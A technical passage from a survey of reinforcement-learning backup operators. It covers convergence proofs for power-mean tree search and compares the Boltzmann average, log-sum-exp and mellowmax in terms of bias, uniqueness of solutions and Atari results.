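P( |V̂ₙ − V| > ε ) ≤ c n^(−α) ε^(−β)

for every n and every ε above n^(−α/β). The exponent α sets how quickly an error of a given size becomes rare as visits accumulate, and β sets how much rarer large errors are than small ones. With α = 4 and β = 8, quadrupling the visits divides the bound by 256, and so does doubling the size of the error. Whenever α is half of β, the typical error therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

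Averages of independent, bounded rollouts satisfy this condition for any β, as long as α is at most β/2, because the probability of a large error decays exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power. The proof then has to show that the condition also holds further up the tree, both at action nodes, which average over random outcomes, and at state nodes, which take a power mean over actions.

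### Averaging over chance outcomes

Suppose an action leads to one of M states, and the planner's estimate of each state's value concentrates at rate (α, β). The planner combines these estimates, weighting each by how often its state occurred. Dam and colleagues prove that the resulting action value, Q̂ₙ, concentrates at the same rate if α ≤ β/2.

The proof splits the error into three parts: the error in the average reward, the difference between the observed transition frequencies and the true probabilities, and the error in the estimated values of the next states. The first two involve only independent samples, so large errors in them are exponentially rare. For the third, each next state almost always receives at least half its expected number of visits, and the concentration bound on that state's estimated value then applies.

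Rare outcomes add little error to the average over next states. A next state with probability 0.01 gets about a hundredth of the visits, so its value estimate is about ten times noisier than if it had received all of them, but it also has only a hundredth of the weight in the average.

### The power mean at one node

At a state node that the search has visited n times, Stochastic-Power-UCT picks the action with the highest value of

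Q̂(a) + C n^(b/β) / T(a)^(α/β)

where T(a) counts the tries of action a. The parameter b must be greater than 2, less than α and at least α/2. If the action values concentrate at rate (α, β), then the power mean concentrates around the best action's value at the rate

α′ = (b − 1)(1 − b/α), β′ = b − 1.

The argument has four steps:

1. As in Shah and colleagues' proof, errors larger than the bonus are rare. Their probability is at most c C^(−β) n^(−b), however often the search has tried the action.
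2. This limits the visits to inferior actions. If an action's value is Δ below the best, its bonus falls to Δ/2 after (2C/Δ)^(β/α) · n^(b/α) tries. From then on, the search picks it only after an unusually large error.
3. The error of the power mean is at most the sum of two terms. One is R times the inferior actions' share of the visits, where R is an upper limit on the values. The other is the power mean of the individual estimation errors.
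4. The concentration bound makes large values of both terms rare.

The third step avoids the exponent 1/p on the inferior actions' share. The power mean of the true values lies between their ordinary mean and the best value, so inferior actions lower it by at most R times their share. By Minkowski's inequality, estimation errors then change the power mean by at most their own power mean.

Dam and colleagues recommend setting α = β/2 and b = β/4, which gives a bonus of the same form as in Shah and colleagues' algorithm:

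C n^(1/4) / T(a)^(1/2).

In the running example with C = 0.25, the second step allows about 625 visits to action B and 69 to action C after 10,000 simulations. Those visits would lower the ordinary mean by 0.017. After a million simulations, the reduction would be 0.0017, so running a hundred times as many simulations makes it a tenth as large.

### The induction up the tree

The proof combines these results by induction. At the maximum depth H, each value is an average of independent rollouts. The chance lemma extends the concentration bound to the action values above, and the node theorem extends it to the state values above those. The argument then repeats level by level up to the root.

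Each state node weakens the exponents, as in Shah and colleagues' proof. With the recommended settings, β becomes β/4 − 1 and α stays at half of β. Since b must exceed 2, β must exceed 8 at the root. It must therefore exceed 36 one level down, 148 two levels down and 596 three levels down.

At the root, the expected error is the integral over ε of the probability that the error exceeds ε. Dam and colleagues bound this probability by 1 for ε below n^(−1/2) and by the concentration bound above it. The result is

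| E[V̂ₙ(s₀)] − Ṽ(s₀) | ≤ O(n^(−1/2))

where Ṽ(s₀) is the depth-limited optimal value of the root state.

The rate is the same for p = 1, the algorithm Shah and colleagues had already analysed. The theorem shows that a planner can use a power mean and still converge, but it gives no reason to expect better results than with the mean. Any advantage would have to come from the constants, which the rate omits.

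The proof also bounds the expected absolute error, and no choice of backup could improve this rate for that error. Even with a single action, the average of n independent returns with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected absolute error of about 0.4/√n. The backup can reduce the error from combining several actions but can't remove the sampling noise in the returns.

The constants in the proof are too large to predict the error of an actual search. One factor is (2K − 1)^β, where K is the number of actions. With three actions and β = 36, it is about 10²⁵.

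### What the 2024 theorem assumes

The theorem requires a fixed, finite p, values between zero and a known limit, and a fixed depth. Every simulation in the analysed version runs to that depth, whereas practical planners usually stop a simulation when they add a new node. The exploration constant C must also take a value that depends on the gaps between actions, which the planner doesn't know.

The best action at each node must also be unique, because the second step of the node proof divides by the gap Δ, which is zero for an action that ties with the best. Ties are common in planning. On an open grid, for example, going right and then up takes as long as going up and then right.

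The root result concerns the estimated value. The action values at the root also converge, so the planner eventually recommends an action that is best for the depth-limited problem, but the theorem gives no rate for simple regret, the value lost by following the recommendation.

Orders above 2 need the further condition 0 < α − β/p < 1. With the recommended bonus, α = β/2, so the condition becomes

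β (1/2 − 1/p) < 1.

Since β must exceed 36 one level below the root, p must be below about 2.12 even in a tree with a single level of actions. The limit on p is about 2.03 with two levels and 2.01 with three. Dam and colleagues tested p = 2.2 and several higher values with this bonus, but their theorem covers none of them. Other settings of α, β and b allow somewhat higher values of p, but they give a different bonus.

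The chance lemma also doesn't quite match the algorithm. Its Q̂ₙ uses the latest estimate of each next state's value, as the original Power-UCT does, whereas Stochastic-Power-UCT averages past estimates.

### A proof for every finite order

*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, a paper from September 2026, closes these gaps for a related algorithm, GS-Power-UCT. It proves that the expected absolute error at the root is O(n^(−1/2)) for every fixed, finite p ≥ 1. The proof uses the same bonus, holds for any positive C and allows ties.

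To handle old value estimates, the proof bounds the average of their errors. If the error at a state's k-th visit is about 1/√k, the average error over the first n visits is about 2/√n, which is roughly twice the latest error but shrinks at the same rate. The actual lemma is more general and holds for any choice of up to n distinct visits, even if the search's own estimates influenced that choice.

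For the power mean, the proof compares the values raised to the power p. If the best action's value V∗ is positive and no value exceeds L, the error at a node is at most

p (L/V∗)^(p−1) · (W + G).

Here W is the visit-weighted average of the errors in the action values, and G is the amount by which inferior actions lower the ordinary mean. Tied actions add nothing to G, so the best action need not be unique. If V∗ is zero, all the action values are also zero. A separate argument shows that every action then gets a substantial share of the visits and every estimate approaches zero.

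The factor in front of W + G grows quickly with p. With L = 1 and V∗ = 0.8, it is 1 for the mean, 2.5 at p = 2, 7.8 at p = 4 and about 75 at p = 10. The bound must cover cases in which a rarely visited action looks much better than it is. Suppose the best action is worth 0.5 and the search wrongly estimates another at 1. If that other action has 1% of the visits, the power mean is too high by 0.007 at p = 2 and by 0.14 at p = 10. With 0.01% of the visits, the error at p = 10 falls to about 0.005. The error at high p therefore does become small eventually, but only once the overestimated action has almost none of the visits.

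The proof doesn't cover the maximum (p = ∞), because its constants may grow without limit as p increases. The simpler argument for Max-UCT shows that the maximum backup converges if the search keeps trying every action, but it gives no convergence rate. In three of the five problems used to test GS-Power-UCT, tuning led to p = ∞, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

### Sharing states in a graph

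An ordinary search tree stores a separate node for each route to a state. On a large grid where an agent can move only right or up, the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves lead to only 11 cells. GS-Power-UCT stores one node for each combination of state and depth, so all the routes to a cell share one estimate.

For a fixed set of simulations that covers this grid, sharing raises the average number of visits per node at depth ten by a factor of 1,024/11, or about 93. This factor compares two ways of storing the same simulations. It doesn't measure how much better the graph planner performs, because a tree planner running on its own would choose different simulations.

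Including the depth in each node's label also prevents cycles. If an agent returns to a state two steps later, the planner uses a different node for it. Every link leads from one depth to the next, so the induction works as it does in a tree. After each simulation, the planner updates only the nodes on the path it followed, not every node that leads to the shared state.

Another version, GS-Power-UCT-F, shares more data by keeping one node per state at all depths. However, this mixes values that should differ because different numbers of steps remain. The paper illustrates the problem with one state whose only action returns to it and gives a reward of 1 each time. The discount factor is 0.5, the search depth is 2, and the planner assigns the value 0 at the end.

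The depth-limited value at the root is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, since the value one step later is 1. With a shared node, each simulation adds two numbers to the same average, q. The deeper backup adds 1 and the one at the root adds 1 + 0.5q, so in the long run

q = (1 + 1 + 0.5q) / 2,

which gives q = 4/3. More simulations bring the planner closer to 4/3, not 1.5. It is also further from 2, the value of the task with no depth limit. The order p makes no difference because there is only one action. Here the way the planner stores states has changed the value it computes, even though the backup operator is the same.

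For full merging, the paper proves an error bound relative to the true optimal value, with no depth limit:

B + C′ n^(−η).

The term C′ n^(−η) shrinks with more simulations, while B depends on errors in the values the planner assigns at the end of a simulation. If those errors are at most e and every inferior action is more than 2γe below the best, then B = γe. In the example, e = 2 and B = 1, while the actual error is 2/3.

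The guaranteed exponent η can be very small. It must be below 1/2 and below 1/p, but when γ is close to 1, another condition is much stricter. At γ = 0.99, with four actions and three possible outcomes for each, η must be below about 0.003. A thousand times as many simulations would then reduce the second term by only about 2%. This is only the rate that the proof guarantees, and the algorithm may converge much faster.

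Searching deeper doesn't guarantee that the bias disappears. Another variant, GS-Power-UCT-F⁺, increases the search depth with the logarithm of the number of simulations, reaching a depth of 44 for 10,000 simulations at γ = 0.9. Even in a deep search, a shared node may contain values from simulations that stopped just after reaching it. If the method for assigning final values is fixed, the bound approaches zero only when those values are already correct for every reachable state.

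### Continuous actions

A planner with continuous actions can't try every action even once, so Stochastic-Power-HOOT repeatedly divides the range of actions into smaller regions. Dam gives a convergence rate of n^(−ζ) for it, where ζ lies between 0 and 1/2 and depends on the algorithm's parameters and the depth of the tree.

A region's score includes a polynomial bonus for few visits and an allowance that shrinks by a constant factor with each division. The allowance is there because the actions tried in a region may miss its best one. The proof assumes that regions shrink steadily and that the value does not drop too sharply near the best action. If it did, the search could miss a narrow peak in a region where values are otherwise low.

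Dam treats the smallest regions as a finite set of actions, so the proof can apply the power mean to them. The number of divisions must grow with the number of simulations. If each division halves the allowance and α is half of β, a search with 10,000 simulations needs at least seven levels of division, or 128 regions.

The rate is probably well below the upper limit of n^(−1/2). In the node theorem, the ratio of the new exponents is

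α′/β′ = (1 − b/α) / (1 + d′ + β/α)

where d′ is a positive constant. The conditions on b, α and β make the numerator at most 1/2 and the denominator more than 3, so the ratio is below 1/6. Integrating the concentration bound as in the 2024 proof would therefore give a rate slower than n^(−1/6). At that rate, halving the error takes more than 64 times as many simulations.

The proof for Stochastic-Power-HOOT reuses the 2024 lemma for chance outcomes, although the algorithm also averages old value estimates. The proof has the same extra condition for p above 2 and assumes a finite number of states. This assumption excludes the simulated robots in Dam's experiments, whose positions and speeds vary continuously.

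### Passing uncertainty up the tree

The planners above store one number for each value and use visit counts to judge its reliability. Wasserstein MCTS, the 2023 planner in which Dam and colleagues back up barycentres of normal distributions, stores a standard deviation σ alongside each mean m. With the distance they chose, the barycentre is given by a pair of power means:

m(s) = [ Σₐ w(a) m(s, a)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

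σ(s) = [ Σₐ w(a) σ(s, a)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

where w(a) is the action's share of the visits. The means follow the same update as in Power-UCT. An action's standard deviation is γ times the visit-weighted average of the standard deviations of the states that followed it.

Suppose each return in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 60, 30 and 10 tries, the standard deviations of the three estimates are 0.065, 0.091 and 0.158. The state's standard deviation is 0.082 at p = 1, 0.087 at p = 2 and 0.126 at p = 10. A higher order gives more weight to the least certain action, even if that action has a low value.

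These figures overstate the uncertainty of the ordinary mean. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the mean over all 100 returns is only 0.05. The barycentre formula doesn't include this cancellation, so it makes the search more cautious about the state's value.

The planner can use the standard deviations to choose actions. One version replaces UCT's bonus with C σ(s, a) √(ln N), where N is the number of visits to the state. Another uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each action's distribution and picks the action with the highest draw. In the running example, Thompson sampling would choose A about 96% of the time and B about 4%.

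For the version with Thompson sampling, Dam and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing an inferior action at the root falls at least as fast as some negative power of n. They also bound the bias of the root's value by a term proportional to log n / n. This is consistent with the 1/√n limit above, which applies to the average absolute error, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the bias.

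The proof assumes that an action's average return after T tries is normally distributed, with a fixed mean and a variance proportional to 1/T. This implies that large errors are exponentially rare, and the 2006 proof for UCT couldn't justify that kind of assumption inside a tree. The result therefore supports Thompson sampling for a single decision with normal errors better than it supports the full tree search.

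## The three operators called softmax

The softmax operators weight each action by an exponential of its value, so how much an action counts depends on its distance from the best one in units of the temperature τ. For K actions the weights are

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

These Boltzmann probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so an agent can also use them as a policy. In most of machine learning, "softmax" means this function, which turns a list of values into a list of probabilities. A backup has to return a single number instead. Lee and Na (2024), in *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning*, define the three softmax backups side by side:

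- Boltzmann average: B = Σₐ π(a) Q(a)
- Log-sum-exp: L = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/τ)
- Mellowmax: M = τ log [ (1/K) Σₐ exp(Q(a)/τ) ] = L − τ log K

In the running example with τ = 0.1, the exponentials for A, B and C are about 2,981, 403 and 7, which add up to 3,392. The probabilities are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, so the Boltzmann average is 0.775, compared with a maximum of 0.8. The natural logarithm of 3,392 is 8.129, and multiplying it by τ gives 0.813 for log-sum-exp. Subtracting 0.1 × log 3 ≈ 0.110 gives 0.703 for mellowmax.

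| Temperature τ | Mellowmax | Boltzmann average | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.746 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| 0.1 | 0.703 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.640 | 1.139 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.592 | 1.662 |

At any temperature, mellowmax is at most the Boltzmann average, which is at most the maximum, which is at most log-sum-exp. As τ grows, mellowmax and the Boltzmann average fall towards the plain average of 0.533, while log-sum-exp rises without limit. As τ falls, all three approach the maximum, but mellowmax does so much more slowly. When one action is clearly best, the errors of the other two shrink exponentially in 1/τ, while mellowmax stays about τ log K below the maximum.

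### Log-sum-exp as a reward for randomness

Log-sum-exp is the best value an agent can achieve if it earns a bonus for choosing at random. The entropy of a policy q is H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) log q(a). It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action, and log K if it picks all K actions equally often. Suppose the agent chooses q to maximise

Σₐ q(a) Q(a) + τ H(q).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this problem for τ = 1, and the same steps work at any temperature. The objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Setting its derivatives to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

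Q(a) − τ log q(a) − τ − η = 0

for every action. The best q(a) is therefore proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), which makes it the Boltzmann probability π(a). Write Z for the sum of the exponentials. Then τ log π(a) = Q(a) − τ log Z, so Q(a) − τ log π(a) equals τ log Z for every action. The objective is the average of these identical terms, so its maximum is τ log Z, the log-sum-exp value.

This also gives the relation L = B + τ H(π), which Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) use to compare the operators in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*. The Boltzmann average B is the expected action value under the random policy π, and log-sum-exp L adds the entropy bonus τ H(π). In the running example, B is 0.775 and the bonus is 0.038, so L is 0.813.

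The same optimisation bounds the gap between log-sum-exp and the maximum. The agent can pick the best action and forgo the bonus, so L is at least the maximum. No policy earns more than the maximum from the actions or more than τ log K from the bonus, so L exceeds the maximum by at most τ log K. The gap reaches this limit when all the actions have equal value. For three actions at τ = 0.1 the limit is 0.110, but the gap in the running example is only 0.013 because A's value is well above the others.

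During planning the agent can collect a bonus at every later state, so the action values that solve the log-sum-exp version of the Bellman equation can exceed the true ones by up to γτ log K/(1 − γ). With three actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.99 at γ = 0.9 and 10.9 at γ = 0.99.

Mellowmax solves almost the same problem, but it replaces the bonus τ H(q) for randomness with a penalty τ (log K − H(q)) for the lack of it. If every state has K actions and the task never ends, the values under the two versions differ by the same constant in every state, so both rank the actions identically. Otherwise their rankings can differ. Log-sum-exp favours states that leave many choices open, as in the ten-state chain described earlier, while mellowmax makes ending the task early more attractive.

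### Gumbel noise and overestimation

Economists derive log-sum-exp differently. In their models of repeated choice, each action carries a random extra payoff that the agent sees before choosing but the economist never sees. If these payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean 0, scale τ and standard deviation 1.28τ, the expected value of the best action is exactly the log-sum-exp of the original values, and the agent chooses action a with probability π(a). Kang proves that this model and the entropy bonus lead to the same values and the same policy, so observing the agent's choices can't distinguish them.

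The economists' calculation also gives the overestimation bias of a maximum when the errors are Gumbel instead of normal. For three equally good actions, the expected maximum exceeds the largest average value by τ log 3, or 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for normal errors. An agent really earns this excess if the randomness represents extra payoffs that it can see, but a planner gains nothing from noise in its estimates. If the planner backs up log-sum-exp, it adds a second overestimate to the one the noise already causes.

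Pan and colleagues prove that, for the same noisy estimates, the bias of the Boltzmann average is at most that of the maximum, which is at most that of log-sum-exp. This follows because the three values are in the same order. The next table uses the case from the discussion of the power mean's bias, with two actions tried equally often, the better one worth 0.5, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The temperature is 0.1.

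| Value of the second action | Mellowmax | Boltzmann average | Maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.021 | +0.036 | +0.056 | +0.090 |
| 0.4 | −0.020 | 0.000 | +0.020 | +0.049 |
| 0.3 | −0.045 | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.024 |

The zero in the middle row is exact. For two actions whose true values differ by Δ, with independent normal errors of variance σ², the Boltzmann average is unbiased when τ = σ²/Δ. Δ is unknown during planning and varies from state to state, so one temperature can't remove the bias everywhere.

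### Why the Boltzmann average can have two answers

Value iteration has a single answer when the backup is a non-expansion, whose output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. For a smooth operator there is a simple test: at every point, the absolute values of its partial derivatives must add up to at most 1. The derivative of the Boltzmann average with respect to Q(a) is

π(a) [ 1 + (Q(a) − B)/τ ].

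These derivatives always sum to 1, but the derivative is negative for any action whose value is more than τ below the Boltzmann average. If the values of two actions differ by 2τ, the derivative is 1.09 for the better action and −0.09 for the other. Raising the better action's value by a small amount and lowering the other's by the same amount therefore raises the Boltzmann average by about 1.18 times that amount.

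A negative derivative also means that a state's value can fall when the estimate for one of its actions rises. In the running example at τ = 0.1, raising B's estimate from 0.60 to 0.62 lowers the Boltzmann average from 0.7749 to 0.7732. B's higher estimate gives it more weight, most of which comes from A.

Michael Littman gave a numerical counterexample in 1996. At τ = 1, actions worth 100 and 1 have a Boltzmann average of almost exactly 100, and actions worth 1 and 0 have an average of 0.731. The average changes by 99.269 between the two cases, although neither action's value changes by more than 99.

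A small violation of the non-expansion property is often harmless. With two actions, the absolute derivatives of the Boltzmann average add up to at most about 1.20, so discounting still shrinks the errors if γ is below 0.83. At higher discount factors, the Bellman equation with this average can have more than one solution.

Value iteration with the Boltzmann average can settle at different values depending on where it starts, even in a problem with one state and two actions. Stopping ends the task with a reward of 0, and continuing earns 0.2 and returns to the same state. With γ = 0.98, continuing forever is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10. At τ = 1, value iteration settles at 0.325 if it starts from 0 and at 9.98 if it starts from 10. When the estimate is 0.325, continuing looks only slightly better than stopping and gets 63% of the weight, which keeps the estimate low. When the estimate is near 10,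 continuing gets nearly all the weight, which keeps it high. Both solutions exist at temperatures between about 0.67 and 1.52. Below that range only the high one remains, and above it only the low one.

Asadi and Littman published what they believed to be the first example of a decision problem with two such solutions in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The problem has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06. They tested it with SARSA, a learning algorithm whose target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. When the agent picks actions with Boltzmann probabilities, this target is on average a Boltzmann backup. The learned values never settled, because random updates kept moving them between the two solutions.

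In another experiment, value iteration was run on 200 randomly generated problems. With the Boltzmann average, it failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on eight of the 200 problems, and three problems had more than one solution. With mellowmax, it always finished and found a single solution, taking 201 rounds on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann average.

### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax to keep the smoothness of the Boltzmann average without this instability. The derivative of mellowmax with respect to Q(a) is the probability π(a), so the derivatives are nonnegative and sum to 1.

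Mellowmax is therefore a non-expansion. Suppose the action values change gradually from one list to another, with no value changing by more than ε in total. At each moment, mellowmax's rate of change is the average of the action values' rates of change, weighted by the current probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so mellowmax changes by at most ε. Log-sum-exp differs from mellowmax only by the constant τ log K, so it has the same derivatives and is also a non-expansion.

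A unique solution can still be far from the correct value. In the problem of stopping or continuing, mellowmax at τ = 1 has one solution, which gives the state a value of 0.243 instead of 10. Continuing still ranks above stopping, but a planner choosing one step earlier between this state and a sure reward of 1 would take the reward. At τ = 0.05, mellowmax gives 8.27, while the Boltzmann average has a single solution of almost exactly 10.

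*Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (Gan, Zhang and Tan, 2020) later proved that the action values under mellowmax differ from the optimal ones by at most γτ log K/(1 − γ). In the example at τ = 0.05, this bound and the error in the value of continuing are both 1.70, so no smaller bound holds in general.

Mellowmax has another drawback when the agent needs a policy. Its derivatives are the Boltzmann probabilities, but averaging the values with those probabilities gives the Boltzmann average, which is higher than mellowmax. Asadi and Littman therefore look for the most random policy whose average value equals the mellowmax value. The solution is again a Boltzmann policy, but its temperature varies from state to state and has to be computed numerically. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the matching policy has a temperature of 0.26 and picks A 64% of the time, compared with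 88% at the original temperature.

Two further experiments tested this policy. In a simulated taxi task with rewards of 1, 3 or 15 for delivering one, two or three passengers, SARSA did about as well with it as with an ordinary Boltzmann policy. Both did much better than a policy that usually picks the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes picks a random one. In a simulated moon landing with a neural network as the policy, the mellowmax version had a higher average return than the Boltzmann version when each used its best temperature. The landing experiment used no value backup, so it did not test mellowmax as a backup operator.

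### The Boltzmann average in Atari games

Two years later, Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, put the Boltzmann average back into Q-learning and found that it did better than the maximum. They first bounded how far it can fall below the maximum at one state:

maxₐ Q(a) − B ≤ (K − 1) · max{ τ/(1 + 2τ), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(1/τ)) }

where Q_max is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The first term inside the braces covers actions within 1 of the best, and the second covers the rest. Each further round of value iteration can lose this much again, discounted by γ. After many rounds the action values are therefore never above the optimal ones, and they fall below them by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the one-state bound. This result doesn't assume that value iteration converges. Even when the values keep moving, they stay within the range.

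That range can be very wide. With 18 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the bound on the shortfall is 140, although no value can exceed 100. Pan and colleagues proved a bound of τ log K/(1 − γ), which is 29 here and is tighter than the earlier bound except at high temperatures.

Song and colleagues also proved that the shortfall falls to zero exponentially as 1/τ grows, at a rate that depends on the gap between the actions' values. For two actions with a gap of Δ, the shortfall is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). With Δ = 0.2, it falls from 0.024 at τ = 0.1 to 0.0036 at τ = 0.05. But when the gap is about 1.28τ, the shortfall is about 0.28τ, so a bound that holds for every gap can shrink only in proportion to τ.

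Song and colleagues' lower bound on the shortfall, δ/(K exp(δ/τ)), needs a correction. They define δ as the largest difference between two actions' values at any point in the computation, but their proof works only when δ is the difference at the step in question. If the actions have equal values at that step, the shortfall is zero, even if their values differ at other steps.

Their theorem on overestimation assumes that all actions at a state are equally good and that each estimate has an added error. Under these conditions, the Boltzmann average overestimates no more than the maximum does at any temperature, and its overestimate grows steadily as τ falls. This is because the derivative of the Boltzmann average with respect to 1/τ is the variance of the action values under the Boltzmann probabilities, which is never negative. When the actions are not equally good, the bias can be negative,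 as in the last row of the bias table.

For the experiments, Song and colleagues changed DQN's learning target to use the Boltzmann average of the next state's action values instead of the maximum. They didn't change how DQN chose actions, so better exploration can't explain the results. They made the same change to Double DQN and also tried mellowmax in DQN. Each version played six Atari games with five random seeds at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives average test scores. The DQN columns use the best of the three temperatures for each game, and the last column uses τ = 0.1 throughout.

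| Game | DQN, maximum | DQN, Boltzmann | DQN, mellowmax | Double DQN | Double DQN, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 | 10,578 | 11,191 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 | 2,294 | 2,546 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 | 96,373 | 104,049 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 | 285 | 304 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 | 5,524 | 6,588 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 | 5,695 | 6,254 |

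The DQN columns favour the two softmax operators because their scores there are for the best of three temperatures, chosen after the results were known. The last column doesn't have this problem, and the Boltzmann average still beat the maximum in all six games, though some differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. In Q\*bert, for example, it scored 613 points more than the maximum, but both versions' scores had standard deviations above 1,300.

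The temperature strongly affected scores in some games. Double DQN with the Boltzmann average scored 6,254 in Seaquest at τ = 0.1, 2,701 at τ = 0.2 and 272 at τ = 1. Gradually lowering the temperature during training didn't produce better policies than keeping it fixed.

Song and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The networks trained with the Boltzmann average predicted lower values than DQN, which fits the theorem on overestimation, and their gradients, the signals that adjust the network's weights, were smaller and less variable. In Asterix, DQN's predictions and then its gradients grew out of control, which accounts for its score of 197. The two effects occurred together, so the experiments can't separate them. The experiments do show that a backup with the wrong target can lead to better decisions than the correct backup when a neural network supplies the values.

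### What later work made of it

Pan and colleagues removed the wrong target by lowering the temperature as learning proceeds. If round k of value iteration uses temperature τₖ, the error after t rounds is at most

γᵗ · (initial error) + log K · Σₖ γ^(t−k) τₖ.

The weight of each old temperature in the sum shrinks with every iteration, so the sum goes to zero whenever τₖ does. The iteration then converges to the optimal value, even though the operator may not be a non-expansion at every step. In the problem of stopping or continuing, the temperature eventually falls below 0.67, where the low answer no longer exists.

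Their version of DQN uses a temperature of 1/(c t²) and adjusts c during training. It beat DQN in 40 of 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, and raised the median score from 85% to 104% of a human player's, counting random play as zero. With c held constant during training and tuned for each game, it beat DQN in 33 games and reached nearly the same median. As the temperature approaches zero, the operator approaches the maximum, so its protection against overestimation fades.

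Gan and colleagues objected that mellowmax ignores how likely the agent is to choose each action and so smooths too much. Their soft mellowmax replaces the equal weights 1/K with Boltzmann probabilities at a second temperature. In four small games it scored higher than mellowmax, the Boltzmann average, DQN and Double DQN. The Boltzmann average also beat mellowmax in all four, by small margins compared with the spread between runs, and DQN, which uses the maximum, scored below both. The convergence guarantee applies only when soft mellowmax is almost identical to mellowmax. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a mellowmax temperature of 1, it requires the second temperature to be above 485 million, which makes the weights practically equal.

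Lee and Na brought the convergence results into one framework. They prove that Q-learning with the maximum, log-sum-exp or mellowmax converges to the solution of its own Bellman equation if the samples are independent. For the Boltzmann average, they prove only that the values end up in a region around the optimal ones. The size of this region is proportional to γτ log K/(1 − γ), and it grows when the algorithm updates some actions much less often than others. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) gives error bounds for log-sum-exp and the Boltzmann average after a finite number of updates.

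Some researchers choose an operator more for its mathematical properties than for its bias. *Damped Anderson Mixing for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) speeds up learning by combining several earlier value estimates. Its theory requires a backup that is differentiable and a non-expansion. The maximum isn't differentiable where two actions tie, and the Boltzmann average isn't a non-expansion, so the method uses mellowmax.

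Ties also motivate a recent use of softmax in statistics. In *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) seek a confidence interval for the best long-run average reward that any policy could achieve, using only records of an existing policy. When two actions are nearly equal, small errors in the data can change which one looks best, and standard methods for confidence intervals fail. They put a softmax into the Bellman equation itself, which makes the target a smooth function of the data but introduces a small, deliberate error.

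The Boltzmann average and mellowmax can both underestimate, as the bias table shows and as Song and colleagues found in their tests. In their 2026 review of methods against overestimation, Li and colleagues group both operators with methods that use the same value function to choose an action and to value it. They describe the whole group's bias as always positive, which is true of the plain maximum but not of these two operators.

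### How softmax relates to the power mean

The power mean and log-sum-exp are versions of the same formula on different scales. Give each action a weight w(a), with the weights summing to 1, and define the weighted log-sum-exp as

L_w = τ log Σₐ w(a) exp(Q(a)/τ).

Now write U(a) for exp(Q(a)) and p for 1/τ. The formula becomes

L_w = log [ Σₐ w(a) U(a)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

so the weighted log-sum-exp is the logarithm of a power mean of exponentials, with order 1/τ. Equal weights of 1/K give mellowmax. Ordinary log-sum-exp gives every action a weight of 1, so its weights sum to K, and this is why it can exceed the maximum.

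On the original values, a power mean behaves much like a softmax whose temperature depends on the size of the values. If μ is the weighted mean of the action values and v their weighted variance, L_w is approximately μ + v/(2τ) when the values are close together. The corresponding approximation for the power mean is μ + (p − 1)v/(2μ). The two agree when

τ = μ/(p − 1).

The running example's values are not especially close together, but the match is still good. The table uses the visit shares as weights in both formulas:

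| Order p | Matching τ | Power mean | Weighted log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.762 | 0.764 |

The matching temperature is proportional to μ, so a fixed order p acts like a higher temperature in states with higher values. This is why adding a constant to all the rewards pushes the power mean towards the ordinary mean.

Adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the output of all three softmax operators and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Programs use this property to avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the largest value first and adding it back at the end. Otherwise, the running example at τ = 0.001 would require computing exp(800), which is too large for standard computer arithmetic. The softmax operators also work with negative values.

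Rescaling the values changes how the softmax operators behave unless the designer rescales the temperature by the same factor. If the running example's values were 80, 60 and 20, all three operators at τ = 0.1 would be within 0.11 of the maximum of 80. If they were 0.008, 0.006 and 0.002, the Boltzmann average would be almost the plain average, and log-sum-exp would return 0.115, more than fourteen times the largest value. A power mean of fixed order scales by the same factor as the values.

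Unlike the ordinary mean and the maximum, the power mean and the softmax operators therefore require the designer to know something about the rewards. The power mean needs a sensible zero point, and the softmax operators need a temperature that suits the size of the differences between actions.

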